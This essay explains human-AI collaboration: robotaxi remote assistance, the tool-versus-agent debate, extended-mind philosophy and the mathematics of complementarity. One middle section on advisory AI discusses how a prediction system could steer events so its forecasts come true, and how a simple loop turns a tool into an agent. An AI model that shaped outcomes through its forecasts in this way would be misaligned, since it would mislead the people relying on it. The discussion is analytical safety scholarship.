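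As Aurora's example shows, a truck can keep itself safe by pulling over but may still need a person before it can deliver its load. How often that happens is unknown. All seven companies refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The senator then asked the federal road safety regulator to investigate, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026).

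Staffing levels put only a loose limit on how often people help the cars. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43. That is too few for continuous remote driving but could still allow frequent advice. If an exchange took 30 seconds, 70 people could handle 8,400 an hour, nearly three for every car. Waymo's letter says that the software resolves the vast majority of its requests before an assistant answers, and that requests per mile have fallen, but it gives no figures.

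The standard scales do not account for this help. At Level 4 of the scale from the engineering body SAE International, the car does all the driving without human intervention, within a restricted area or set of conditions. SAE counts remote assistance as advice, not driving, so a car can request help any number of times and stay at Level 4. On Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is the passenger, who names a destination and then mostly observes, and the assistant in Michigan is not included.

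On 12 January 2026, in Austin, Texas, a Waymo car with nobody in it stopped for a school bus that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and stop arms out. According to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car sent a remote human assistant in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant's answer, "No", led the car to drive past the bus. Nobody was hurt. Five other vehicles also passed the bus illegally.

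Markey's office sees the case as a reason to doubt the companies' assurance that their software would ignore dangerous advice, and that seems right. The office also wonders whether the assistant lacked an American driving licence or saw outdated images. Both explanations seem less likely, because Waymo requires a local licence and the car was standing still beside a bus that had not moved. Whatever caused the wrong answer, the car had done the right thing until a person advised it. In the equation a = g(s, m), the software gave too much weight to the message (m) and too little to the situation (s), which is the same mistake careless operators make with AI.

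### Speed, scale, errors and blame

At 35 miles an hour, the speed limit on that street in Austin, a car travels nearly 16 metres a second. Waymo's signal takes about 150 milliseconds to reach an American centre, and the car moves a little over two metres in that time. The person there then needs seconds to look and reply, and in five seconds the car would travel 78 metres. No remote person can help with an imminent collision at that speed, so Waymo leaves braking and swerving to the software. A mammogram can wait a day for a radiologist, so the machine's speed matters more for reducing labour than for saving patients.

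Autonomy also lets a few people support many machines. Waymo reports more than 400,000 trips a week with about 70 assistants on duty. A feedback-only system needs an operator for every case and may take more of the operator's time, as happened with AI Consult, where visits were longer.

Errors also scale, because a fault in shared software can recur in any car that meets the same conditions, whereas a tired taxi driver endangers only the people around one car. Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles in December 2025 to update their software after cars had passed stopped school buses. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that in 2026 three Waymo cars drove without authorisation into a section of freeway closed for construction. California then barred the company's driverless cars from all freeways because such incursions had continued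 despite an earlier restriction and attempted fixes.

Feedback-only AI can repeat an error just as widely, since every clinic using a model gets the same model. But its errors must pass through many separate people, some of whom will stop them. The protection depends on those people, and Penda's clinicians let through more than half of the harmful recommendations. Shared software also has the advantage that one correction can reach a whole fleet, whereas a clinic must coach its staff one by one.

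Whether an act can be undone depends mostly on the act. A programmer can restore the old version of a file whether she or an agent changed it, but neither can recall a sent email. Feedback-only AI adds a pause before every act, so a person can reject a bad idea before it does any harm. Level 4 agents try to pause only before consequential steps. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that this is difficult, because the agent must recognise which steps are consequential. For example, an agent might treat a website update as routine when the update also deletes bookings.

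Autonomy does not necessarily make responsibility harder to assign. With feedback-only AI, a person always takes the action, so there is somebody to ask for reasons and, often, to blame. An autonomous system lacks that person, and Feng and colleagues note a concern that this makes accountability harder to trace. But in Austin a single company, Waymo, supplied the car, wrote the question and was responsible for the assistant's work. Holding Waymo to account is arguably easier than dividing the blame for a bad prescription among a clinician, her employer and the maker of a language model. Responsibility is harder to assign when a user starts an agent that combines one company's model with another company's tools.

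### Is AI that only informs safer?

Long before there were useful agents, people argued that developers of powerful AI should keep it to giving advice. The argument depends on four claims:

- AI without action authority cannot do harm directly.
- The person who must act will recognise harmful advice and refuse it.
- Developers can make AI highly capable without giving it goals of its own, and can keep it that way.
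- Advice brings enough of the benefits for people to do without autonomous action.

Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew an early distinction between tools and agents in a May 2012 essay to the Singularity Institute, a group that studied the dangers of advanced AI. Both calculate which action would best achieve some aim. An agent then carries out the action, while a tool shows the user the action, its likely results and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which finds and displays a route but does not drive the car.

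Almost by definition, such a tool cannot do harm directly, but it can influence events through its operator. Preventing harm therefore depends mostly on the operator's ability to refuse.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, criticized that point in a reply the following month. People can judge a route because they care about only a few of its features, such as time and distance. A plan to cure a disease has too many consequences for any summary to list. The software must select the ones that matter to people, and to do so reliably it needs a good model of what people value, but supplying that model was the difficult problem the tool was supposed to avoid.

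The reply is a strong objection to plans that nobody can check, but a weak one to advice that somebody can. Vyonne Njeri could check the language model's advice by putting a stethoscope on a baby's chest, without understanding the model. A reviewer given 10,000 lines of new code has no equally quick test and may end up trusting its summary. So the safety of advice depends on whether checking it is much easier than producing it, which varies from task to task even with the same model.

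"Cyborgism", a proposal that Nicholas Kees Dupuis and a writer known as janus published in February 2023, aims to keep people closer to the work of alignment research, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They wanted researchers to work through language models that only continue a text, instead of handing the research to autonomous agents. The researcher generates many continuations, follows the promising ones and abandons the rest. She directs the work throughout and sees it develop, rather than judging a finished plan. Dupuis and janus recognised that this might not speed up the research much, and that the same methods could help people who are making AI more powerful. The approach also takes unusual skill and patience, so it suits a small group of researchers better than an office.

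Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and his colleagues give the fullest defence of the claim about goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that would explain the world and estimate probabilities without trying to make anything happen. They recognise that a system meant only to predict could still come to influence events. Suppose it forecasts that a bank will fail, and depositors who read the forecast withdraw their money. Their withdrawals make the forecast come true, and training that rewards accurate predictions would favour more forecasts like it.

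The defences Bengio and colleagues suggest include a training objective that does not depend on the system's interactions with the real world, so that no forecast can score better by changing events. Another is to restrict the system to counterfactual questions, such as what would happen to the bank if nobody ever read the answer. Reading the answer cannot make that prediction true, but the prediction may be wrong about the real world, where people do read it.

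Even if both defences work, somebody else can undo them. Karnofsky's tool and agent differ only in the last step, and a short program can supply that step by repeatedly querying the system for the next action and carrying it out. Safety then depends on who has access to the system as well as on how its makers trained it. Bengio and colleagues do not expect agents to disappear, and one use they foresee for a Scientist AI is as a guardrail that blocks an agent's dangerous actions. This is probably a good trade, but a system that can block actions has some authority to act and no longer only provides information.

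Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that the risks to people rise as users cede more control, and that developers should not build systems that can write and run their own code beyond predefined constraints. They think semi-autonomous agents, over which people keep some control, offer a better balance of risk and benefit, depending on the task and the kind of human involvement. Their definition of full autonomy differs from the one used here and would not cover a robotaxi that keeps to its approved software.

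Giving an agent more control plausibly tends to increase risk, because an agent with fewer checks has more chances to do damage before anyone notices. The car in Austin was an exception, since it was safer before a person advised it. More generally, Feng and colleagues argue that when information is too complex for users to follow, their interventions may introduce errors the agent would have avoided. But small mistakes can compound when nobody intervenes, so they think the risks of Level 5 agents may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They are more open to such agents in closed environments, where the consequences cannot reach the outside world.

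The claim that advice is enough is plausible in a clinic, where the clinician is in the room anyway, but implausible on a road, where advice to brake would often arrive too late. Waymo reports in its letter that its cars had 90 per cent fewer crashes causing serious injury or death over their first 127 million driverless miles than human drivers had in the same areas. If the figure is even roughly right, a rule that AI may only advise drivers would lead to more deaths. However, the figure comes from the company, and remote staff were available to help, so it measures cars and people together. Developers also face commercial pressure to sell systems that complete tasks on their own. The case for keeping AI to advice is therefore strongest where an operator has time to check the advice and can do so without relying on the machine.

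## Whether a person and a machine can form one intelligence

Steve Mann thought that a person and a wearable computer could produce one intelligence between them, and people now say similar things about office workers and chatbots. The phrase "joint intelligence" can carry at least three claims:

- **The performance claim** is that the pair does better than the person alone. This is a measurement.
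- **The unit claim** is that anyone who wants to understand how the work gets done should study the pair as one system. This is a choice of method.
- **The mind claim** is that the machine is literally part of the person's mind. This is metaphysics.

Evidence for one of these claims may not support another. Penda's clinicians made fewer errors when they had AI Consult, which supports the performance claim. But this may not show that AI Consult was part of their minds, because clinicians also do better with a stethoscope, and few people conclude that a stethoscope is part of a clinician's mind.

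The performance claim is the most modest, but even it has limits. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, discuss its stricter version, in which the pair must also beat the AI. They point out that researchers can calculate this result only afterwards, when they know the right answers, so a clinician can't use it to decide whether to follow the advice in front of her. The result is also relative, since an unskilled person and an inaccurate program can together beat both of their separate scores and still do badly. A score also doesn't explain how the pair produced its result, which is the subject of the unit claim.

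### Engelbart and the trained human

Two years after Licklider's paper on symbiosis, the American engineer Douglas Engelbart took the person and machine together as his unit of study. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), he proposed to find out how people reach their present level of effectiveness before trying to raise it. A person affects the world only through limited motor channels, such as the hands and voice, and learns about it only through limited senses. A modern engineer's advantage over her distant ancestors must therefore be partly due to what she has learned to do with those channels.

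Engelbart called his unit H-LAM/T, which the Doug Engelbart Institute spells out as humans with the language, artefacts and methodology they have trained to use, operating as a system. For a clinician in Nairobi, the language includes the names of symptoms, and the artefacts include the stethoscope and the record system. The methodology is the order in which she examines a patient, and training lets her combine these without stopping to think.

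He uses a typewriter to show how the parts connect, an example that Diagrammatica reproduces. The typist's finger movements are human processes that set off artefact processes, the movements of the key linkages. Deeper human processes select the word, and deeper mechanical ones put ink on the paper. The typed word depends on the whole chain, so a better keyboard helps only a typist who learns to use it.

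This suggests that a new artefact may achieve little until the language, methods and training change to suit it. Penda's experience fits. The language model stayed the same throughout, but treatment errors fell mainly after the coaching and other changes, which would be hard to explain by studying the model alone.

Erik Hollnagel and David Woods, who study how people work with complex machines, later popularised the term "joint cognitive system" for a person and a machine analysed as a single unit. The best-known worked example of this comes from aviation.

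### How a cockpit remembers its speeds

In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Edwin Hutchins (1995) studied the cockpit of an airliner, the McDonnell Douglas MD-80, with the methods psychologists use on one person's memory. Hutchins, a cognitive scientist and pilot, had watched crews at work on more than 100 flights.

Airliners have wings that suit fast flight. To fly slowly enough to land, the crew must extend slats and flaps, movable surfaces that enlarge the wing and change its shape. Each setting has a minimum safe speed, which depends on the weight of the aircraft. Below that speed the wing comes closer to stalling, which means losing its lift. The crew can't just extend everything early, because fast air puts too much load on the flaps. They therefore need the right speeds for that day's weight, and they need them during the busiest part of the flight. This is how they manage it:

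1. A display on the instrument panel shows the aircraft's weight, say 121,600 pounds. One pilot flies, and the other opens a booklet of cards at the page for 122,000 pounds. The card lists a minimum of 227 knots with slats and flaps in, 177 with the slats out and 152 with the flaps at 15 degrees. The landing speed is 128 knots with the flaps at 40 degrees.
2. The pilot with the booklet puts the card where both can see it and reads the speeds aloud. The other pilot reads them back.
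3. The pilots slide four small pointers, called speed bugs, around the rim of each airspeed dial to mark those speeds. They do this 25 to 30 minutes before landing, while they have time.
4. As the aircraft slows, the needle approaches the bug at 227 knots. The pilot flying calls "Flaps 0", the setting that extends only the slats. The other pilot checks the speed and moves a lever to the matching label. They do the same as the needle approaches the later bugs.
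5. On the final approach both pilots use another bug, an orange one at the target speed. Its base is about ten knots wide, so if the needle points at any part of it, the speed is within five knots of the target. The pilot who is not flying calls out larger errors.

After step 3, neither pilot needs to remember the number 177. They have a different and easier task, seeing whether a needle is near a mark. Hutchins thought it was wrong to call the bugs a memory aid, because the pilots' memories are no better than before. The cockpit as a whole does the remembering, in the sense of storing information and using it later to organise action.

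The analysis shows what a memory test on each pilot would miss. The card lists the weight as well as the speeds, and it usually sits a few inches below the weight display, so either pilot can notice if the booklet is open to the wrong page. Some of the useful structure was accidental. Pilots had learned to use the width of the orange bug's base as a ruler, but a Boeing engineer told Hutchins that the specifications for a similar dial did not fix that width.

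Hutchins described his account as somewhat stylised, and he never saw a crew fail to set the speeds. His account explains how the system works much better than how often it fails. *How a cockpit forgets speeds (and speed-related events)* accepts that Hutchins's approach improved on studying pilots one at a time, but argues that it still falls short of describing the cockpit as a joint system. Both sides agree on the unit to study but disagree about how to study it.

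A speed bug stays where the pilot puts it and contributes only what came from the crew or the card, whereas a language model adds content that nobody in the room supplied. This is compatible with the unit claim, which only requires that somebody trace where information comes from and where it goes, but it makes the mind claim harder to defend.

### Otto's notebook

*Rethinking Giftedness in the Age of Generative AI* distinguishes research on distributed cognition, which concerns how people and artefacts coordinate cognitive work, from extended-mind theory, which concerns when an outside resource becomes part of one individual's cognitive system. Hutchins studied distributed cognition, so he did not need to suppose that a speed bug belongs to a pilot's mind.

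The classic case for the mind claim is *The extended mind*, by the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers (1998). It begins with Tetris, the computer game in which a player fits falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds. Rotating it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button, and players often do this to find out *whether* the shape fits.

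Clark and Chalmers then imagine a player with a brain implant that turns shapes as fast as the button does. Most people would accept that the implant takes part in her thinking. But the button does the same job, and the only obvious difference is that it is outside her skull. They conclude that when a part of the world does something we would call thinking if it happened in the head, that part of the world is part of the thinking. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

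The philosopher Brie Gertler notes that this argument covers only processing, and that Clark and Chalmers need another for beliefs. Their second argument concerns Inga and Otto, who both want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York. Inga recalls that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes everything he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks there too. The argument runs as follows:

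1. Inga believed that the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it, since the information was in her memory.
2. Stored information counts as a belief because of the role it plays. It is there when she needs it, and together with her wishes it explains what she does.
3. The entry in Otto's notebook plays the same role for Otto.
4. Being outside the skull makes no difference unless it changes that role.
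5. So Otto also believed that the museum was on 53rd Street before he opened his notebook, and his belief was partly on paper.

To support the third premise, Clark and Chalmers imagine a twin of Otto who mistakenly wrote down 51st Street as the museum's address. The two men have identical bodies and brains, but the twin walks to 51st Street, and the simplest explanation is that he believes the museum is there.

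Clark and Chalmers also go through the differences between Otto and Inga. Somebody might steal Otto's notebook, but drink or surgery might damage Inga's memory. Otto can't read his notebook in the shower, but Inga can't consult her memory while she sleeps, and she still has her beliefs then. Otto has to look at his notebook, while Inga just remembers, but a person whose memories appeared as text before her eyes, like the robot's in *The Terminator*, would still have memories. These replies are convincing about each difference taken separately, but they don't support the argument's second premise, and someone who thinks that a belief needs more than the right role will reject that premise.

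Clark and Chalmers thought that only some handy sources are part of the mind. Otto's notebook is a clear case because he rarely acts on a relevant matter without consulting it, can get at the information easily, automatically accepts what he reads, and consciously accepted it when he wrote it down. They were unsure whether the last of these is necessary. They thought the internet would probably fail on several counts, and that some cases have no definite answer.

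### The pencil that knew arithmetic

In *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is concluding that a thing is part of someone's thinking because it is closely connected to her. The paper opens with a joke that illustrates the fallacy: Why did the pencil think that two and two make four? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. Nerves connect to muscles and make them contract, but a nerve is not part of a muscle.

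They are right that connection alone proves nothing, but Clark and Chalmers may not have relied on connection alone. *Coupling, Constitution and the Cognitive Kind*, Clark's reply, suggests that his critics may want "merely to terminally embarrass" the friends of the extended mind. One answer to the joke is that a part of a thinking system need not think, since no single brain cell thinks that two and two make four either. Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, deny that the main argument commits the fallacy, and the premises above support them, because the notebook qualifies because of what it does for Otto. Piredda (2017), in *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, also defends the thesis.

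Adams and Aizawa also argue that doing the same job as thinking is not enough if the process is of a different kind. They propose that thinking must involve "non-derived content", which is meaning that does not come from convention. The written word "dog" means a dog because English speakers use it that way, whereas a thought about a dog has its meaning without any such agreement. The writing in Otto's notebook gets its meaning from convention, so by their criterion it is not part of his thinking.

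Clark's counterexample was a person who solves a problem by imagining overlapping circles that stand for sets, since circles stand for sets only by convention. Adams and Aizawa replied that the convention explains only how people came to have the image. Similarly, nobody could picture a car before engineers invented cars, but that does not make the picture's meaning a convention. This reply seems fair, but their condition is weaker than it looks because it requires only that a process involve *some* non-derived content. Otto's reading and remembering, taken as one process, includes plenty of such content in his head, so the condition excludes the notebook only if one has already decided to judge the notebook separately.

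Adams and Aizawa also argued that brains and devices process information on different principles. As evidence, they listed things that brains could do and consumer electronics could not, such as process language, recognise faces in varied conditions and drive cars. Software now does all of these, so this evidence no longer holds. Their argument could still be right, since a program might produce fluent sentences in a very different way from a brain. But they also conceded that psychology has no well-established theory of what makes a process cognitive, and until it has one, the claim that a device can be part of a person's mind remains open.

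### Clark and his critics on generative AI

Clark (2025), in *Extending Minds with Generative AI*, argues that humans naturally build hybrid thinking systems out of brains and other resources, and that this should change how people see the threats and promises of AI. In an interview quoted by Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education, Clark says he expects people to extend their minds routinely with personalised AI, if the stored information is properly integrated with the knowledge in their brains.

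A language model might also be extended by outside resources. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) consider Digital Andy, a chatbot that draws on philosophical material outside its language model when it answers. The model doesn't need retraining because the chatbot uses retrieval-augmented generation, in which software looks up documents and passes them to the model, rather as Otto looks up an address. Smart, Clowes and Clark ask whether the model and its documents make up an extended system of their own.

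*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) objects that a language model, used sensibly, is "consulted, not extended". Otto's notebook counts as part of his mind partly because he accepts its contents automatically, whereas a sensible person checks a model's answers because they are unreliable in ways that are hard to predict. The paper instead calls such systems "AI extenders", a term from José Hernández-Orallo and Karina Vold that does not require automatic acceptance. It also warns that an extender, unlike a notebook, can manipulate its user.

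The objection is a good one against the idea that a whole chatbot could be part of somebody's mind, but it is weaker against particular uses. Clark and Chalmers treated their conditions as matters of degree and allowed that trust might hold in only one domain, as when a regular customer relies on a waiter to know his favourite meals. Someone who has checked hundreds of a model's spelling corrections may reasonably accept the next one unchecked while still checking the model's legal advice.

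### From a calculator to an answer nobody in the room can check

The table applies the conditions to four tools. Clark and Chalmers wrote them for beliefs, so they fit the calculator less well.

| Tool | Available when needed | Accepted without checking | Accepted by the user in the past | Part of the mind? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calculator its owner always carries | Yes | Yes | No, each answer is new | Perhaps as processing, not as belief |
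| Otto's notebook | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if role is enough |
| Chatbot that remembers its user | While the service runs | Often | Only what she told it | Perhaps the stored facts |
| Assistant whose answers she cannot assess | While the service runs | Only blindly | No | Doubtful |

The calculator shows why processing and belief need separate arguments. Before its owner presses the keys, she does not believe that 17 times 24 is 408, and the calculator does not store that fact for her. But the calculator does a job that would count as thinking if she did it in her head. It fails Mann's test of constancy, but Clark and Chalmers require only that it be available when she needs it.

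A chatbot with a memory is only partly like Otto's notebook. Suppose a woman mentions that she is allergic to penicillin, and the chatbot brings this up months later when she asks about an infection. The stored fact is much like one of Otto's entries, but he wrote his own, while software selects and rewords hers. If she had said that her son was allergic and the software recorded the allergy as hers, the entry would be something she never accepted. Even when the entry is correct, the advice the model bases on it is new.

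She also depends on a company to keep the record. New Scientist reports Clark's concern that people who extend their minds into online services become vulnerable if those services stop. *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability* (Oliveira, 2025) proposes maintainability as a further condition for human-AI cases. Otto can maintain his notebook himself, but most users can't do the same for a chatbot.

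An example of the last case is a shopkeeper who reads no German and receives a contract in German from a supplier. She asks an assistant whether the contract lets the supplier raise prices during the year. The assistant answers that it does not, and she signs. She has no way to assess the answer, and asking the assistant to explain would only give her more text that she can't assess.

The less she is able to judge an answer, the more completely she has to accept it, and so the better she meets the condition of automatic acceptance. A rule that counts such helpless trust in favour of a shared mind must be incomplete. Otto's acceptance is different because he judged the information when he wrote it down. That is a good reason to keep earlier judgement as a condition, though Clark and Chalmers were ready to drop it.

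She may still have good grounds for trust, but they have to come from outside the answer itself. Ferrario and colleagues suggest looking at the pair's track record. If people working with an AI in a certain way have often done better than either alone, that is some evidence that the method is reliable for that task, and it gives others a reason to accept the result. But the record has to come from similar cases. A lawyer's success with an assistant is weak evidence that a shopkeeper who can't read the contract will succeed with the same one. An update to the model can also make an old record useless, and a good average can hide poor results for one group of users.

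Calling them a pair is also a problem because, on the contract, she only relays the assistant's answer. She does better than she would have alone, so the performance claim is true of her, but she can never do better than the assistant.

Credit follows the same division. Clark and Chalmers wrote that when an action in the world helps someone think, credit for knowing should spread to the world. That seems fair in the cockpit, since the crew chose the card, set the bugs and could explain every number. The shopkeeper can take credit for asking a good question and, if she had reason to think the assistant reliable, for choosing it, but she can't take much for reading the contract correctly. Adams and Maher offer a condition that explains why. They hold that thinking spreads across a connected system only if the whole system takes responsibility for what it means. If the supplier disputes the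 clause, the shopkeeper is bound by her signature but can't defend the reading, and the assistant that produced the reading isn't bound by anything.

Creative work often falls between the cases of the shopkeeper and Otto. A novelist may accept a sentence from a model that she would never have thought of but recognises at once as right. *Generative midtended cognition* (2024) coins the word "midtended" for cases like this, between what a person intends and what a tool extends. The novelist can at least judge the sentence, so she has a better claim to credit than the shopkeeper, though how much better depends on what she rejected and changed.

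### What survives without the mind claim

If the mind claim is false and Otto's notebook is only a very useful object, we are left with what philosophers call embedded cognition. According to *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms*, its supporters deny that any part of the environment is literally part of the mind. They can still say that thinking depends heavily on the environment.

If the mind claim is false, the performance claim still holds, because Penda's error rates are the same whether AI Consult is part of a clinician's mind or a box on her screen. The unit claim holds too. Hutchins's account of the five steps requires only pilots, cards and pointers, and an investigator who wants to know why a crew flew too slowly would still have reason to examine all of them. If the mind claim is true, it adds little support to either claim. Otto's twin would then have an extended mind, but he would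 still walk to the wrong street because his notebook has the wrong address.

Some ethical concerns remain even if an AI system only supports a person's thinking and is not part of it. Clark and Chalmers suggested that interfering with a person's surroundings might sometimes be as serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) argues more cautiously that a company needs a justification for systematically disrupting a system that someone relies on to reason, in proportion to what the user loses. The paper adds that the user often has evidence the company lacks about whether her reliance is productive or harmful. That is plausible for what the system does for her, but less plausible for whether its answers are true, because someone who relies on those answers is badly placed to notice when they are wrong.

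## The conditions for a pair to beat both of its members

The shopkeeper who relied on an assistant to read her German contract did better than she would have alone, but she could not do better than the assistant. To compare the pair with each member, let E_H be the share of cases the person gets wrong alone, E_A the share the AI gets wrong alone, and E_P the share the pair gets wrong.

- **Augmentation** means E_P < E_H. The pair makes fewer errors than the person alone.
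- **Synergy**, or complementarity, means E_P < min(E_H, E_A). The pair makes fewer errors than the better of its two members.

Augmentation is easy to achieve when the AI is accurate. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that a person can then improve just by following the AI's advice every time, which raises the question of why the person is involved at all. Synergy requires the person to contribute something the AI lacks.

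### Different knowledge and different skills

A clinician may have information that the AI lacks. Vyonne Njeri heard a whoosh in a baby's chest that AI Consult could not hear, while the software flagged a heart rate that had not worried her. *A Taxonomy of Human and ML Strengths in Decision-Making* (2022) lists such differences in information as a potential source of synergy. But an alert about the heart rate adds nothing if the clinician has already taken that rate into account. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) therefore measures whether each member's decisions contain information that the other does not use.

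The members may also look at the same evidence but be good at different cases. Suppose a radiologist and a program each read 60 routine scans and 40 unusual ones. The program gets 58 of the routine scans and 27 of the unusual ones right, for a total of 85. The radiologist gets 46 and 34 right, for a total of 80. If the program handles the routine scans and the radiologist the unusual ones, the pair gets 92 right. This requires sorting the scans by type, but not judging who is right about a particular scan.

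This gain disappears if the program is also better at the unusual scans. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, 2026) summarises a proof of this by Donahue and colleagues. They assume that for each type of case, the pair's error rate lies between those of its members. The pair therefore can't beat a member that is at least as good as the other at every type. The radiologist could still help by catching the program's individual mistakes, but the assumption excludes this.

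### One hundred cases

In many pairs, both members judge every case and somebody has to settle the disagreements. Suppose they judge 100 cases, each with two possible answers. The person is right in 80 and the AI in 85, and their errors are independent, so the AI is equally likely to be wrong whether the person is right or wrong. Both are then right in 68 cases (0.80 × 0.85 × 100), only the AI in 17, only the person in 12 and neither in 3.

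They disagree in 29 cases. If the pair keeps every answer they agree on, it starts with 68 right answers. To beat the AI's 85, it must correctly resolve more than 17 of the 29 disagreements (59 per cent). The table compares this case with two variations.

| | Independent errors | 12 shared errors | AI right in 95, independent errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 68 | 77 | 76 |
| Only the AI right | 17 | 8 | 19 |
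| Only the person right | 12 | 3 | 4 |
| Neither right | 3 | 12 | 1 |
| Disagreements | 29 | 11 | 23 |
| The pair must resolve more than | 17 of 29 (59%) | 8 of 11 (73%) | 19 of 23 (83%) |
| Best score from choosing between the answers | 97 | 88 | 99 |

If the errors are independent, settling each disagreement by coin toss would give an average of 82.5 right answers, which is enough for augmentation but not for synergy.

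When the members share 12 errors, each is as accurate as before, but the person can correct at most three of the AI's errors. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) derives conditions on how the members' errors must correlate for a pair to gain, and reports that current models do not naturally meet them on several forecasting benchmarks. Prompting the models to make errors different from people's had little effect.

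A stronger AI is also harder for the pair to beat. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) models a person who misuses some of the AI's advice, and finds that the pair can beat both members only if the AI's capability falls within a certain range. If the AI is too weak, the misuse does more harm than the advice does good, and if it is too strong, the AI does better alone. The range narrows as the person and the AI share more of the same information. When they share little, the range has no lower limit, and even a weak AI helps.

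The general rule for two-option cases follows from the table. Let u be the number of cases in which only the better member is right, and v the number in which only the weaker one is. To beat the better member, the pair must resolve more than u/(u + v) of the disagreements correctly. If the members' accuracies are fixed, so is u − v, and each extra shared error lowers both u and v by one, which pushes the fraction towards 1.

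The rule is easier to apply if one treats the AI's answer as the default. The person can match the AI without any skill by always accepting its answer. The pair gets one more case right each time she correctly overrides the AI, and one fewer each time she wrongly does. The pair therefore beats an AI that is more accurate than she is if her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones. With independent errors, if the AI alone gets 85 cases right and she overrides it ten times, seven of them correctly, the pair gets 85 + 7 − 3 = 89.

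*When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves this rule and its counterpart, that a person who is more accurate than the AI must switch to its answer rightly more often than wrongly. It applies both to seven clinical data sets in which clinicians gave an answer, saw the AI's and then gave a final one. With knee scans, the AI was more accurate than the radiologists, who kept their own answer against the AI's rightly 202 times and wrongly 238 times. Their final answers were 77 per cent correct, compared with 80 per cent for the AI. With videos of colorectal lesions, the doctors were more accurate than the AI. They switched to its answer rightly 827 times and wrongly 540 times, and their accuracy rose from 77 to 80 per cent.

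Synergy appeared in three of the seven data sets, and in all three the clinicians were more accurate than the AI. Campagner and colleagues attribute the other four results to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI erodes people's efforts to correct it, but their own counts suggest that clinicians in those data sets were too stubborn more often than too deferential. They kept their own answer in 68 to 87 per cent of disagreements, and they lost far more cases by wrongly keeping it than by wrongly giving it up. Five of the seven data sets used a simulated AI, which may have affected how clinicians treated its advice.

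### How much confidence helps

If the 29 disagreements all look alike to the person, the best she can do is follow the AI every time, which leaves the pair at 85. To do better, she needs some sign of when to keep her own answer, such as how confident she and the AI each are.

*Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2022) studied this with 1,200 photographs of things such as bears, boats and ovens, each distorted at four levels. In the study, 145 people chose one of 16 labels for each picture they saw and rated their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image-recognition programs gave a probability for every label. The researchers combined the human and program answers statistically. No participant saw a program's answer, so automation bias could not affect the results.

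In their model, each member gives every label a hidden score, and the right label tends to score higher. Let d_H and d_A measure how far the right label stands out for the person and for the AI, relative to the noise in their scores. Let ρ be the correlation between the two members' noise. In the simplified version that Steyvers and colleagues analyse, the accuracy of the best combination rises with r, where

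r² = (d_H² + d_A² − 2ρd_Hd_A) / (1 − ρ²).

Some algebra turns this into

r² = d_A² + (d_H − ρd_A)² / (1 − ρ²).

The first term is the AI's own contribution and the second is what the person adds. The second term is never negative and is zero only when ρ equals d_H/d_A. The same holds with the members swapped. An ideal combination therefore never does worse than the better member, and nearly always does better, even if the other member is much weaker. But it requires knowing d_H, d_A and ρ, and a radiologist looking at an alert knows none of them.

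For the pictures, the estimated correlation was about 0.4 between a person and a program but about 0.7 between two people or two programs, which is why a mixed pair can be useful. Steyvers and colleagues used "complementarity" in an unusual sense, to mean that a mixed pair beats both a pair of people and a pair of programs. This happened only when the person and the program were about equally accurate.

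Using both members' confidence also made the pair much more accurate. On the most distorted pictures, accuracy was 63.6 per cent when only the chosen labels were combined, 72.2 per cent when confidence was added, and 74.8 per cent after also correcting for each member's typical errors. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making* also treats calibration as a key condition for synergy when people work with language models that outperform them.

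### No free lunch

A member is calibrated if its probabilities match how often events happen. Of all the patients to whom a calibrated doctor gives a 75 per cent chance of illness, 75 per cent are ill. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that even two calibrated members cannot safely combine their judgements by averaging their probabilities or following whoever is more confident.

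The following example, built with the method in their proof, has 18 patients.

| Patients | Person's estimate of illness | AI's estimate | Truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75% | 33% | Healthy |
| 2 | 33% | 75% | Healthy |
| 6 | 75% | 100% | Ill |
| 6 | 100% | 75% | Ill |
| 1 | 100% | 33% | Ill |
| 1 | 33% | 100% | Ill |

Both members are calibrated. For instance, the person gives eight patients a 75 per cent chance of illness, and six of them are ill. If each member calls a patient ill when the estimate is above 50 per cent, each classifies 15 of the 18 patients correctly. Averaging the estimates classifies only 14 correctly, because the four patients with estimates of 75 and 33 per cent are all healthy, but their average of 54 per cent means they are called ill. Following the more confident member produces the same four errors.

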